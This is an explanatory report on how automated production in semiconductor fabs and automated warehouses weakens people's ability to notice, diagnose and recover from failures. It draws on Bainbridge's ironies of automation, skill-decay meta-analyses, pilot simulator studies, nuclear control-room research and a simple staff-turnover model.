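# How automated production erodes human ability to intervene: evidence from chip fabs and automated warehouses

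## What intervention requires, and how automated fabs and warehouses work

Automated production is the making, moving or storing of goods by machines under software control, with little human handling. Semiconductor fabs, the factories that make chips on silicon wafers through hundreds of process steps, and large automated warehouses are among its most advanced cases. Machines in both places fail, and people then have to intervene. Intervention capacity is the ability of the people responsible for a system to notice a failure, diagnose it, act on it and restore production. Automation can erode this capacity in several ways: people lose skills they no longer practise, employers keep fewer staff, know-how moves into software or to suppliers, and engineers build plants in which a person cannot physically do the machine's work.

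In November 2024, criminals attacked Blue Yonder, a supplier of supply-chain software, with ransomware. As a result, the British supermarket chain Morrisons lost the warehouse management system for its fresh food and produce, which records where each item is and assigns picking work. *Identifying the Key Vulnerabilities in the Warehouses of the Future* (Rodríguez García, Betts and Ponce, 2025) reports that Morrisons had to go back to manual work in most of its warehouses and rebuild the system.

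### The four steps of intervention

To intervene, people first have to notice that something is wrong, which is harder when the system keeps issuing work from a stale record than when every screen goes blank. They then have to diagnose the problem, because a dead scanner, a dropped network link and a supplier's crippled server can look alike from the loading dock but call for different responses. Next they have to act, perhaps by switching to paper lists and sending people to fetch goods by hand. Finally, they have to restore production by bringing the software back, correcting its record for everything that people moved in the meantime, and working off the backlog.

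These steps require skill, knowledge of the plant's current state, enough people, physical access, time and authority. Some nuclear plants rely on operators to work valves and switches by hand after a fire, so regulators have had to spell out such requirements. In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2007 criteria, *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, an "action" includes diagnosing the problem, deciding what to do, fetching the tools and procedures, walking to the right place, turning the valve and checking that it worked. The plant must show that operators will have instruments that show the need for the action and its effect, working equipment within reach, a means of communication, procedures, training and enough staff. Members of the fire brigade do not count towards that staff, since they will be busy with the fire. Crews must also demonstrate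 the actions periodically.

The NRC measures the time available to act from the first cue to the point when inaction would cause harm. It also distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. An action that a crew completes once in three attempts is feasible, but it is reliable only if different crews can repeat it dependably, in time, under varying conditions. The plant must also allow a margin for things that a drill leaves out, such as a locked door or a stiff handwheel. Most factories have no such rule, but the distinction still applies, because one success with the best shift on duty is little evidence that a manual procedure will work on a Sunday night. The comparison is limited because the NRC's criteria aim at a safe shutdown and leave out repairs, whereas a factory that has stopped safely still has to start again.

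Research on human oversight of AI systems has produced a similar list. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person can oversee a system effectively only with causal power over it, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power includes both access and authority. It excludes "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a setting in which others routinely ignore what the overseer does. Self-control includes the ability to keep paying attention, which any normal person can lose if a monitoring job is dull enough. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on work design theory to suggest that more motivating work could make fitting intentions more likely. The argument by Sterz and colleagues is conceptual and does not establish how often these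 conditions are met in practice.

In both lists, a surplus of one requirement does not make up for a lack of another. A technician who knows a crane thoroughly still lacks the authority to move it by hand if that takes a supplier's password. Ten willing pickers cannot help if nobody knows where the goods are.

### How a 300 mm fab runs

Modern fabs process silicon discs, called wafers, that are 300 mm across. Wafers that need the same processing travel together in a lot, which usually holds 20 or more, according to Romauch and Hartl (2016), in *Capacity Planning for Cluster Tools in the Semiconductor Industry*. Each lot rides in a sealed carrier called a front-opening unified pod. Because chips consist of many layers, the lot returns repeatedly to the same kinds of machine, which the industry calls tools. *Development of Fault Detection Systems* (Fu, 2023) reports more than 1,000 tools on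 a modern line. At Infineon's plant in Villach, Austria, the route can include up to 1,200 production steps, according to the chipmaker's *Lead fab for innovative semiconductors*.

An automated material handling system carries the pods. Its vehicles hang from a one-way track on the ceiling, pick up a pod with a hoist and set it down at the next tool, or in a storage unit called a stocker if no tool is free. At the Dresden fab of the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, more than 800 vehicles run on about 22 km of track, according to IoT Use Case's *Detect downtime in intralogistics earlier*. TSMC's *intelligent operations* describes a transport system that connects several of the Taiwanese company's largest fabs.

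A fab can have staff who know how to move a pod and still be unable to replace its transport system at full volume. In *Trajectory-Initialized Neural Double Q-Routing for Large-Scale Overhead Hoist Transport Systems*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated a fab layout with 608 destinations and up to 200 vehicles, with one to two transport tasks arriving each second, or 3,600 to 7,200 an hour. If a person needed five minutes for each delivery, including the walk back, the same traffic would take 300 to 600 people working at once. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the five minutes is a guess and the task rates are test settings. Carrying some urgent lots by hand is a much smaller job.

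Several layers of software direct this traffic. The manufacturing execution system tracks every lot and determines its next step, and dispatching rules select which waiting lot a free tool takes. When a lot has to move, the execution system sends a request to a material control system. *Learning-Assisted Congestion-Aware Route Scheduling for Semiconductor Fab Material Control Systems* (Yin, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the material control system turns that request into a command with a route through particular stockers, lifts and stretches of track. Lower-level controllers keep the vehicles apart. The paper's data come from a display-panel fab, which has a different mix of transport equipment from a chip fab but divides the work between the two systems in the same way.

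Trouble in this network can be hard to notice and harder to diagnose. A queue at one stocker backs up onto the track that feeds it and slows vehicles in neighbouring areas, so lots may be late in one area because of a fault in another. Some devices report their internal queues only in part, even to the control software. Delays also matter because certain lots can wait only a limited time between steps, so a jam on the ceiling track can threaten the yield (the share of good chips) even when every process tool is working.

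New routing methods may make it even harder to intervene. Gu and colleagues note that sending each vehicle by the shortest path is easy to audit. Their alternative scores each possible turn with a small neural network of 5,825 parameters. In simulation, it performed better than the shortest-path rule with 150 or 200 vehicles but worse with 100. An engineer can use the shortest-path rule to work out why a vehicle went left, but can't get a comparable explanation from the network's parameters. Yin and colleagues' method, by contrast, ranks transport commands by the risk of severe delay, so that staff can review the few riskiest and intervene selectively.

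Inside the tools, automation controls the process itself. A recipe is the stored set of settings a tool uses to process a wafer, such as temperature, duration and gases. (*Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026) uses "recipe" to mean the whole sequence of operations.) Fault detection software monitors sensor readings while the recipe runs and raises an alarm when they leave their normal range. Run-to-run control uses measurements from finished wafers to adjust the settings for the next ones, which corrects for slow drift in the tool. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2023), an industry report on what chip factories will need, forecasts that this control will become finer, down to the single wafer and below, with statistical estimates replacing some physical measurements. This makes outdated knowledge a bigger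 problem for anyone who has to take over, because the settings on a tool today may differ from those an engineer approved last month, and a sound manual correction has to account for what the controller has already changed.

All of this depends on a few central programs. The IEEE roadmap lists "full fab downtime incidents", in which the failure of one critical application stops the entire factory, as a problem to reduce. Alongside it, the roadmap lists software that engineers can upgrade without stopping it, programs that monitor the health of the factory systems, and spare computers that take over when one fails. These remedies are meant to keep the automation running, and they do not include a procedure for people to direct the fab while the software is down.

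### Where people work in a fab

Critical Manufacturing, which sells factory software, wrote in about 2020 that even the most automated fabs were far from being "lights-out" factories, which need nobody on site. People typically either watched a dashboard in a control room and dealt with exceptions, or did repairs and preventive maintenance on the equipment. The company thought error handling was the hardest part to automate, because nobody can foresee every error and covering each case becomes prohibitively expensive. This assessment carries some weight because a seller of automation has little reason to play down what automation can do, but it is now several years old.

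Process engineers, the other large group, develop the recipes and work out why wafers fail, mostly by analyzing data at a desk. *From Talent Shortage to Workforce Excellence in the CHIPS Act Era* (2023) lists process, quality and equipment engineers, along with technicians, among the roles that further automation could change.

Maintenance requires physical work as well as diagnosis. Semiconductor Engineering's *Increasing Roles For Robotics In Fabs* describes how, when a tool drifts out of range, someone may have to diagnose the fault, put on a cleanroom suit and make the correction on the machine. In the same article, Joel Warner, an engineer at Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, says that robots still struggle to fit an O-ring into a tool or drive a screw. Intervention in a fab is therefore split between control-room staff, who have an overview but don't handle the equipment, and technicians,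 who work on the equipment but may see only one tool.

The industry may call a factory "fully automated" even when many people support it from off the production floor. Mark da Silva of the trade association SEMI told Semiconductor Engineering that a completely dark factory is an unrealistic goal, and that a more achievable one is "a facility that can run without intervention for a period of time". The Taiwanese company ASE, which packages and tests chips after they leave the fab, counted 25 lights-out factories by 2021 and had trained more than 600 automation engineers.

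Fabs also vary in how automated they are. Older buildings often have ceilings too low for overhead vehicles. The fab in *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* moves material both automatically and by hand, so staff there practise manual transport every day.

### How an automated warehouse runs

A warehouse does far less to its goods than a fab does to a wafer. It receives, stores, retrieves and ships them. The warehouse management system takes orders from the company's business software and passes work to control programs that run the machines.

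The older machines are conveyors, which carry boxes along fixed lines, and cranes, which travel in the aisles between tall racks and put pallets or bins into numbered places. The experts Rodríguez García and colleagues interviewed generally considered this equipment robust and worried more about newer machines.

Mobile robots are one such type. They commonly drive under a shelf unit, lift it and bring it to a person at a fixed station, who takes out the items shown on a screen. The picker no longer walks, so the shelves need not be in an order that a person on foot could follow. A robot that loses track of its position may go to the wrong place or collide with something. A former engineer at a robot maker ranked this as the robots' greatest weakness. Makers are also moving navigation and planning from the robots to central computers, often in a remote data centre, so a lost internet connection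 can stop robots that have no fault.

Grid storage goes furthest in separating people from the goods. Bins stand in dense stacks under a metal grid, and robots on top of the grid lift them out. To reach a low bin, the robots first remove the ones above it. The stacks have no aisles between them, which saves space but leaves a person no path to a bin in the middle. Rodríguez García and colleagues found that some high-density systems are difficult or impossible to operate by hand in an outage, and that in some cases nobody can reach the stock without power and a network connection.

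A person who can reach the shelves also needs to know which one holds the item. Where software puts goods into whatever place is free, only the database records that location. In a conventional warehouse with fixed locations, staff can still find goods when the computer is down.

People in these buildings still do much of the handling, including unloading lorries, picking single items out of bins, packing orders, clearing jams and repairing machines. Critical Manufacturing lists moving goods into and out of a plant among the hardest tasks to automate. Many warehouses also have high staff turnover and strong seasonal peaks, so a picker on duty during a failure may have started that month. The evidence on all this is weaker than the evidence on fab equipment. Rodríguez García and colleagues relied on 30 interviews, three focus groups, five site visits and a review of published work, which are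 good evidence of how such systems fail but don't measure how often.

### Deskilling of jobs and of people

Deskilling can mean that a job comes to require less skill, or that the people doing it become less skilled. The two often happen together, but not always, and much confusion about automation comes from treating evidence of one as evidence of the other.

When robots start bringing shelves to pickers at a station, the job immediately requires less skill. A picker who knew the warehouse layout by heart still remembers it at first and could return to the aisles the next week. After ten years, the memory will probably have faded. This loss of a learned skill through lack of use is called skill decay. Pickers hired after the robots arrived never learned the layout. A workforce can therefore lose an ability through retirement and turnover, even if none of its members forgets anything.

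Conversely, workers can lose a skill that their job still requires. Suppose a fab expects its control room staff to sequence lots by hand in an emergency. Watching the dispatching software do it for years gives them no practice, and they will need the skill when conditions are unusually bad. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a similar argument in 1983.

Job descriptions, wages and task records can show that work has become simpler. To show that people have lost skill, researchers have to test them, ideally the same people before and after automation, or similar people with and without regular practice. Which skill they test also matters. ASE's 600 automation engineers surely gained skills in their training, but that doesn't show whether they could run a packaging line by hand.

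### Three findings that are easy to confuse

An automated plant sometimes stays stopped because people have lost the ability to run it, though commentators are quick to assume this. Lost ability means that people could once do a task and now cannot, or can do it only slowly and with more errors. Showing this requires a record of how well they did the task before and a plant that still allows them to do it.

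Workers often cannot take over when automation fails because the plant isn't built for it. A manual mode is a way of running all or part of a plant by human decisions and handling when the automation is down, and some plants have none. One retail executive told Rodríguez García and colleagues that with most high-density storage, "when something fails, you have to stop completely and cannot operate". Such a stoppage is evidence about engineering, because it would look the same even if every employee's skills were intact.

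Continuing dependence is different again, and means that the plant still needs people to run or recover. Fab technicians who fit O-rings and control room staff who sort out exceptions are evidence of it. Their presence can be too reassuring, because someone who repairs tools every day keeps that skill but may have no idea how to decide which of several thousand lots should go where if the execution system fails.

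Morrisons' return to manual work shows that most of the affected warehouses had some manual mode and that staff could use it at least in part. This single case does not show that they worked near the normal pace, or that they were worse at manual work than their predecessors would have been.

All three findings can apply to the same fab. It may depend on its technicians, have no manual mode for transport at full volume, and employ a control room crew whose skill at sequencing lots has decayed. Each problem calls for a different remedy. The technicians need successors. Practice can rebuild the crew's skill, but it can't enable them to move 7,200 pods an hour by hand. The fab would need a different design, or its operators would have to accept a fraction of its normal output until the vehicles move again.

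## How skill and awareness fade when people only monitor

When software takes over a task, the people who used to do it often stay on to watch the software, as control room crews do with a fab's dispatching system. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why they may be unable to step in when the automation fails. She reasoned from earlier research on operators in process plants, such as chemical plants and power stations, and took some examples from aircraft cockpits. She did not run a new experiment.

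### Bainbridge's argument

Designers often see the operator as the unreliable part of a plant, so they automate as many of the operator's tasks as they can. The operator is left with the tasks designers could not work out how to automate, which usually include monitoring the automation and taking over from it. Bainbridge argued that monitoring gives people no practice in the skills they need to take over.

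Manual control is the simplest example of a skill that fades without use. Experienced operators have a feel for how strongly and quickly a process responds, so when they move it to a new setting, such as a higher temperature, they make few adjustments and it settles smoothly. Inexperienced operators make it swing around the target. After years of monitoring, a formerly experienced operator may control the plant like a beginner, and may be unable to tell whether the swings come from a fault or from clumsy control. The operator also has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

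Diagnosis depends on knowing how the process behaves. People learn this only by acting on the process and seeing what happens, so classroom lessons are a poor substitute. They also recall it more easily the more often they use it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

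An operator also needs to know what the plant is doing right now. People who control a process by hand keep a running set of predictions and decisions about it, which takes time to build. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over from automation immediately hasn't had that time and must act on very little information.

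Research on vigilance found that people cannot keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Operators therefore have to rely on alarms, which leaves open who would notice a broken one. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, nobody can check its decisions in real time, so operators can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

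Automatic control can also hide a fault by correcting for it. The readings stay normal until the controller can't correct any further, and by then the problem may be beyond anyone's control. Run-to-run control in a fab carries this risk because it adjusts the recipe to make up for a drifting tool, so the wafers may look fine while the tool gets worse. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to monitor for unusual changes like this drift and to fail in a way that people can't miss.

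In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge mentions one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. In her view, part of having a skill is knowing that you can take over, and without that knowledge the job is boring but carries a lot of responsibility.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. Operators get plenty of practice from frequent alarms but none in a plant that almost never fails, so the employer has to supply it some other way. Simulators can provide some of it, but nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so operators also have to learn general ways of working through a problem. This conclusion applies only where people must take over. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, Bainbridge recommended doing it automatically.

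### How the argument has held up

Strauch, in a 2017 review also called *Ironies of Automation*, compared Bainbridge's predictions with accidents, several of which he had helped investigate for the US National Transportation Safety Board. The closest match is the cruise ship *Crown Princess*. Its captain and staff captain entered the wrong sea state into the automatic navigation system, raised the system's steering limit to silence the alarms, and left the bridge to the second mate. When the ship began turning more and more sharply, the mate switched to manual steering. His corrections made the swings larger, until the ship leaned 24 degrees, injuring 298 people. Bainbridge had predicted this kind of oscillation. But the mate's steering skill may not have been the main problem, since he didn't know what settings the others had chosen.

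Automation can hide a fault. When a Boeing 747SP lost power in one engine, the autopilot held the course with larger and larger corrections until it reached its limit and disengaged. The aircraft went into a spiralling dive before the pilots understood what was happening, though they recovered and landed safely. In a 2010 pipeline rupture in Michigan, control room operators misread the alarms for more than 17 hours and twice pumped more oil into the broken line. The supervisors they called in made the same mistake. Bainbridge had warned that a supervisor who also lacks practice will be no better at taking over.

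These cases show that the failures she described do occur, but they are a poor guide to how often, because investigators seldom write reports about takeovers that go well. Strauch also noted that accidents in aviation, refining and nuclear power had become rarer. In the early 1980s the United States commonly had two or three major air transport accidents a year, but as of 2017 it had not had a fatal jet airliner accident since 2013. He attributed the improvement partly to more reliable equipment and to systems that warn pilots about terrain and other aircraft. So automation can make people worse at taking over and still make the whole system safer, because they have to take over less often.

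Some apparent losses of skill are weaknesses the operator already had. In 1994 a turboprop crashed on its approach to Columbus, Ohio, after the captain let its speed fall too low. He had failed two flight examinations, partly because of trouble with instrument approaches, and afterwards usually let the autopilot fly those approaches. Strauch concluded that the automation had hidden an existing weakness.

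### How fast unused skills decay

Accident reports rarely include the earlier test results needed to measure skill decay. Experimenters can measure it by training people and testing them again after a gap with little or no practice. Arthur and colleagues pooled 189 such results from 53 articles in a 1998 meta-analysis. Tatel (2023) reports in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* that they found almost no loss within a day of training (0.01 standard deviations) and a loss of 1.40 standard deviations after more than a year. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person after a loss of 1.40 would score lower than about 92% of people did at the end of training.

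The figure for a year is much less certain than the general trend. About half of the results came from gaps of a week or less, and only 2%, or about four, came from gaps of more than a year. Many of the tasks were also artificial laboratory exercises, such as tracking a moving target.

Tatel therefore assembled a much larger set of studies, limited to skills that involve physical movement. The journal version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 1,344 results from 457 reports. Accuracy fell by a further 0.08 standard deviations for each month without use, and speed by 0.06. People lost half of the accuracy they had gained in training after about six and a half months, and half of the speed after about 13 months. This matters for a plant that relies on rare manual work, because someone who still works quickly may look more competent than they are. However, the two measures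 are hard to separate, since people can hurry and lose accuracy or take care and lose speed.

People also relearn lost skills faster than they first learned them. In the early twentieth century, psychologists taught themselves to type or juggle, stopped for years and then started again. One tested his typing after 25 years and again after 50. The psychologists generally began below their old level but needed less practice to return to it. This helps a crew that has a day to restart a production line, but not one that has ten minutes to prevent damage. Long tests also understate the loss, because people relearn during the test.

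*Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, another meta-analysis, found more decay in tasks that were more mentally demanding. This suggests that a technician may remember how to fit a part long after losing the ability to work out which part has failed. But these estimates describe skills that people rarely or never used between tests. Operators who monitor automation still see the process every day, which might slow the loss.

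### Airline pilots without their automation

Airline pilots offer a good test of whether skill fades when people mostly monitor. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, studied 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots who had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, mostly in automated aircraft. In a simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center, the pilots flew arrivals, approaches and missed approaches (abandoned landings) with different amounts of automation. A co-pilot carried out routine requests but had instructions not to give advice or point out problems.

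All 16 pilots had practised flying by hand from basic instruments during their original training, but only two said they still did so even sometimes. Even so, they did it fairly well. During the arrival, pilots strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude on 2% of assignments with the autopilot and 10% by hand, a difference that was not statistically significant in this small sample. They did worst with partial automation. In the missed approach, pilots who steered by hand but left the engine thrust to the automation missed 38% of their assigned speeds, compared with 6% when they also controlled the thrust.

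The researchers then took away the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and guides it along the route. The pilots had to navigate by radio beacon, which all of them had learned and none still practised. Fifteen of the 16 could tune the equipment, and the same number reached the beacon without trouble. Keeping track of the route was much harder:

- Four pilots failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart.
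- Seven misplaced the point at which they should abandon the landing.
- Three descended below the permitted minimum altitude.
- Six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing.

Only one pilot completed the whole sequence without any of the errors the researchers were counting.

In another test, Casner and colleagues made instruments fail and secretly disabled the warnings. Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many did not identify the fault or respond correctly. When an altimeter lagged, 11 of the 16 compared it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading became false, 15 let the aircraft come close to a stall, and eight set off the stall warning between four and 13 times. After years of flying with automation, the pilots had retained the ability to notice a failure better than the ability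 to diagnose it or choose the right action.

About every two minutes, the researchers also asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. The pilots' minds were elsewhere 20% of the time with the flight management computer on, and 5% of the time when they navigated for themselves. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who actively follow the automation keep their skills better. That may be right, but with 16 pilots the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8, and careful pilots may be better at both paying attention and navigating.

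The study also did not test these pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, or compare them with pilots who had not moved. It therefore shows that they were weak at things they had once learned, but not how far they had declined. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment that did measure decline, in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots kept most of their skill at controlling the aircraft, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of position had deteriorated significantly. Both studies found the same pattern, so skill decay is the most likely explanation for at least part of the newer result.

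In a fab, the comparable skill is keeping track of hundreds of lots and deciding what should happen to each one next. This is more like the pilots' navigation than their handling of the controls. Nobody appears to have run the same test on dispatchers, so how much of this skill they lose is unknown.

### Losing track of the system's state

Even operators in full practice can take over slowly or poorly if they have been monitoring a system and have lost track of its state. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem. Skill decay takes months, but an operator who is only monitoring can lose track within a single shift. The two problems also need different remedies, because recent practice doesn't tell an operator which valve is open now.

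A 1995 experiment automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions. Strauch lists it among the studies that Bainbridge influenced. When the program failed, low awareness of the situation was associated with slower decisions. The results depended on how much control people had kept, and the experimenters thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working on the task to passively receiving the program's output. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored the idea that people who keep doing part of a task also keep track of it, and tested several arrangements between fully manual and fully automatic control.

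Researchers use the term "lumberjack effect" for the broader pattern in which more automation helps while it works and makes things worse when it fails. The name comes from the idea that the taller the tree, the harder it falls. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, base it on a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation (DOA). For each experiment, the meta-analysis gives a rank correlation, which is +1 if performance improves with each step up in automation, −1 if it gets worse with each step, and 0 if there is no consistent direction.

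In routine operation, the average effect of more automation on performance was +0.51 over 16 experiments. When the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand, it was −0.34 over nine experiments. Awareness of the situation also tended to fall as automation increased (−0.29). The gains are better established than the losses, because fewer experiments tested a breakdown and their results were mixed. Five of the nine found worse performance after more automation, and the other four found no effect or a slight improvement.

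The trade-off seemed sharpest where automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose the action. Across that boundary, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but that figure comes from only two experiments, with correlations of −0.82 and −1. If the boundary is real, it matters for fabs, where fault detection software that raises an alarm still leaves the decision to an engineer, while dispatching software selects the next lot itself.

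### Why nuclear control rooms gave a different result

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that these experiments are a sound basis for designing real control rooms. Only four of the 18 tested anyone other than students. One of those gave military staff a task outside their expertise, and another set a futuristic task in a laboratory simulator. That leaves one experiment with air traffic controllers and one with airline pilots.

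In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the predictions of the lumberjack effect on licensed nuclear plant operators. The operators worked through complex scenarios in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room, with four levels of automation for carrying out procedures. The level of automation made no consistent difference to their routine performance or workload. Their awareness of the situation improved with more automation, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts a decline. Jamieson and Skraaning's scepticism had built up over years of such work. Their 2018 paper, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, lists control room automation studies going back to 1997, most of them at the Halden Reactor Project's simulator laboratory in Norway.

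Expertise could account for much of the difference. A licensed operator knows the plant well enough to work out its state from a few readings, while a student who learned a simulated task a few hours earlier has little knowledge to draw on when the automation stops. The kind of automation may matter too. Software that carries out a written procedure follows steps the operators already know, so they can keep up with it and use the time they save to watch the rest of the plant.

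Clear displays are another possible explanation, though the evidence is mixed. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that operators did better when they could see what the automation of individual components was doing. The benefit did not appear in a third experiment, in which the automation carried out procedures.

Jamieson and Skraaning's summary of the nuclear study includes results for routine performance, workload and awareness, but none for manual work after a complete breakdown. Among the experiments with participants other than students, only the one with air traffic controllers has such a result, and it is zero. The nuclear result is therefore good evidence that automation need not reduce awareness, but much weaker evidence about what happens when experts suddenly have to do everything by hand. Wickens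 and colleagues similarly object, in the title of their paper, that the study did not properly test the effect.

A zero in these tables is also easy to misread, because the method ranks two degrees of automation as equal whenever the difference between them is not statistically significant. Expert operators are scarce and simulator time is expensive, so studies of experts tend to be small and can easily miss a real difference.

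The lumberjack effect has reasonable support for people who are new to a task, but it remains unsettled for experts. An experienced fab controller is probably more like the nuclear operators, while a picker who joined a warehouse last month is more like the students. Neither body of research covers how ten years of monitoring affects a crew.

### How rare failures and staff turnover combine

The operators in all these studies had learned the task, but Bainbridge worried that later generations would never get the chance, because the automation would fail too rarely for them to learn. A simple calculation, meant only as an illustration, shows how quickly this can happen.

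Suppose that failures reach each worker at an average rate of *f* a year and that workers leave at a rate of *q* a year. Someone who has never handled a failure replaces each person who leaves. Failures keep turning inexperienced workers into experienced ones, while departures keep removing experienced workers. If *s* is the experienced share of the staff, the gain is *f* × (1 − *s*) and the loss is *q* × *s*. The share stops changing when the two are equal, which gives

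*s* = *f* / (*f* + *q*).

For a staff of 90, with one failure per worker every two years (*f* = 0.5) and an average stay of one year (*q* = 1), the formula gives 30 experienced workers and 60 inexperienced ones. Each year, failures give 30 of the 60 their first experience, and 30 experienced workers leave, so the split stays the same.

A worker who last handled a failure years ago may be out of practice, so it is useful to extend the formula to the share of workers who have handled one in the past six months. In any one job, the most recent event was either a failure or a change of worker. The current worker has recent experience if that event was a failure within the past six months. The probability of this is *s* × (1 − e^(−(*f* + *q*)/2)), where e is about 2.718.

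| Failures per worker per year (*f*) | Leaving rate per year (*q*) | Have ever handled a failure | Handled one in the past six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 92% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 33% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 83% | 22% |

With monthly failures, even a workforce that turns over every year stays experienced. When failures become rare, the experienced share falls to a third. Keeping people for ten years instead of one raises it to 83%, but hardly changes the share who have had practice in the past six months, which is roughly how long people took to lose half of their trained accuracy in the 2025 meta-analysis. An employer can therefore retain its staff and still have a crew that is mostly out of practice.

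The calculation assumes that both rates are constant and independent of each other and of how long someone has worked there. These assumptions don't hold in real plants. Experienced staff may retire at about the same time, and one large failure can give a whole shift experience while the other shifts gain none. Even without such clustering, some crews will have less experience than the average. If a third of the staff have handled a failure and shifts are assigned at random, about 20% of four-person shifts will include nobody with that experience.

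The formula also treats all failures as alike, so it overstates workers' experience of rare ones. Workers who deal with a jammed conveyor every week gain no experience of a corrupted stock database. For database corruption, *f* might be 0.05, or once in 20 years per worker. With an average stay of one year, fewer than 5% of the staff would ever have handled a case.

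## How know-how moves into software and to equipment suppliers

In fabs, experienced staff write down what they know, engineers build it into software, and equipment makers keep knowledge of their machines and sell it as a service. Not every worker then needs to have met every kind of failure, and the fab is protected against some of the losses that come with turnover. These practices also change what people on site need to know, and so what they can do when the stored knowledge doesn't fit the fault they face.

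One example is bringing a drifting etch tool back to target. An etch tool uses reactive gas to remove material from a wafer, for example to cut trenches 300 nanometres deep. As residue builds up on its chamber walls, the tool may cut more slowly and leave the trenches too shallow. The numbers that follow are invented, but such drift is routine.

### In an engineer's head

Suppose the trenches measure 294 nanometres. An engineer who has looked after the tool for ten years could lengthen the etch, clean the chamber, inspect a gas valve or check the measuring instrument. She may remember that this chamber always slows down before it needs cleaning, or that the instrument read low last spring. A pump may sound wrong to her before she can explain why. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people can use but have not written down and often cannot put into words.

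Chipmaking has long depended on such knowledge. Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996), in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies*, wrote that developing many production steps relied on "art and know-how rather than science". Engineers did not fully understand these steps and could not easily reproduce them on different equipment or at another site.

Careful interviews would record some of the engineer's knowledge, but they would miss the cues she doesn't realise she uses and the conditions that have never changed. For example, if the fab has always bought its gas from one source, nobody has had a reason to find out how much impurity the etch can tolerate. A procedure that covered every combination of symptoms would also be too long to use while the tool stood idle.

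Leaving the knowledge in people's heads also has drawbacks. Semiconductor Digest describes a period when fabs rewarded engineers for local fixes to common problems and gave them no credit for adopting another fab's solution. The engineers may have created the problems they fixed, by designing processes that worked only while they were running the equipment. In the 1980s, managers began to insist on standard process modules that several fabs could use. So some expertise that looks irreplaceable is knowledge of quirks that a better process would not have.

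### In a recipe and a control rule

An engineer can write their usual setting into a recipe. If the tool etches 5 nanometres a second and has to remove 300, the recipe sets the etch time to 60 seconds. Every shift then uses the same time, and technicians can load the recipe without knowing why that time was chosen. Engineers can also copy it to 20 other tools in an afternoon.

A fixed recipe can't correct for drift, so engineers add a run-to-run rule. After each wafer, the controller divides the measured depth by the etch time to get the current cutting rate, averages that with its previous estimate, and calculates the time for the next wafer. A depth of 294 nanometres after 60 seconds means a rate of 4.9 nanometres per second. Averaged with the old estimate of 5, this gives 4.95, so the next wafer needs 300 ÷ 4.95, or about 60.6 seconds, to reach the target depth of 300 nanometres. The controller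 makes this correction at any hour without consulting anyone. Staff no longer need to know how far to adjust the tool, and after a while they may stop noticing that it needs adjusting.

The rule records how the engineer responds to drift but not why she believes drift is the cause. If the chamber is fine but the measuring instrument has started to read 6 nanometres low, the controller will lengthen the etch until the instrument shows 300, and the trenches will actually be 306 nanometres deep. Every screen will look normal, but the automation will have turned a harmless measuring error into a fault in the product. An engineer who remembered what happened last spring might have checked the instrument first.

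In *Quality and Me (Part I)*, the manufacturing consultant Baudin notes that TSMC advertises AI, machine learning and advanced process control as its means of improving yield. Baudin regards this as a continuation of what chipmakers were doing 30 years ago. The software has become much more powerful since then.

### In a supplier's diagnostic model

The maker of the etch tool can go further, because it can compare readings from hundreds of similar tools at many customers. A valve failure might occur once in eight years at one fab but every month across all the maker's customers, which is often enough to train a diagnostic model that recognises the pattern early and identifies the part to replace. Samsung's platform for sharing data with its suppliers, for example, makes this comparison easier.

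The supplier's model may well be better at diagnosing a rare fault than the best engineer on site. Staff can now order and fit the part, or give the supplier's technician access, without having to interpret the raw sensor traces or know how each part tends to fail.

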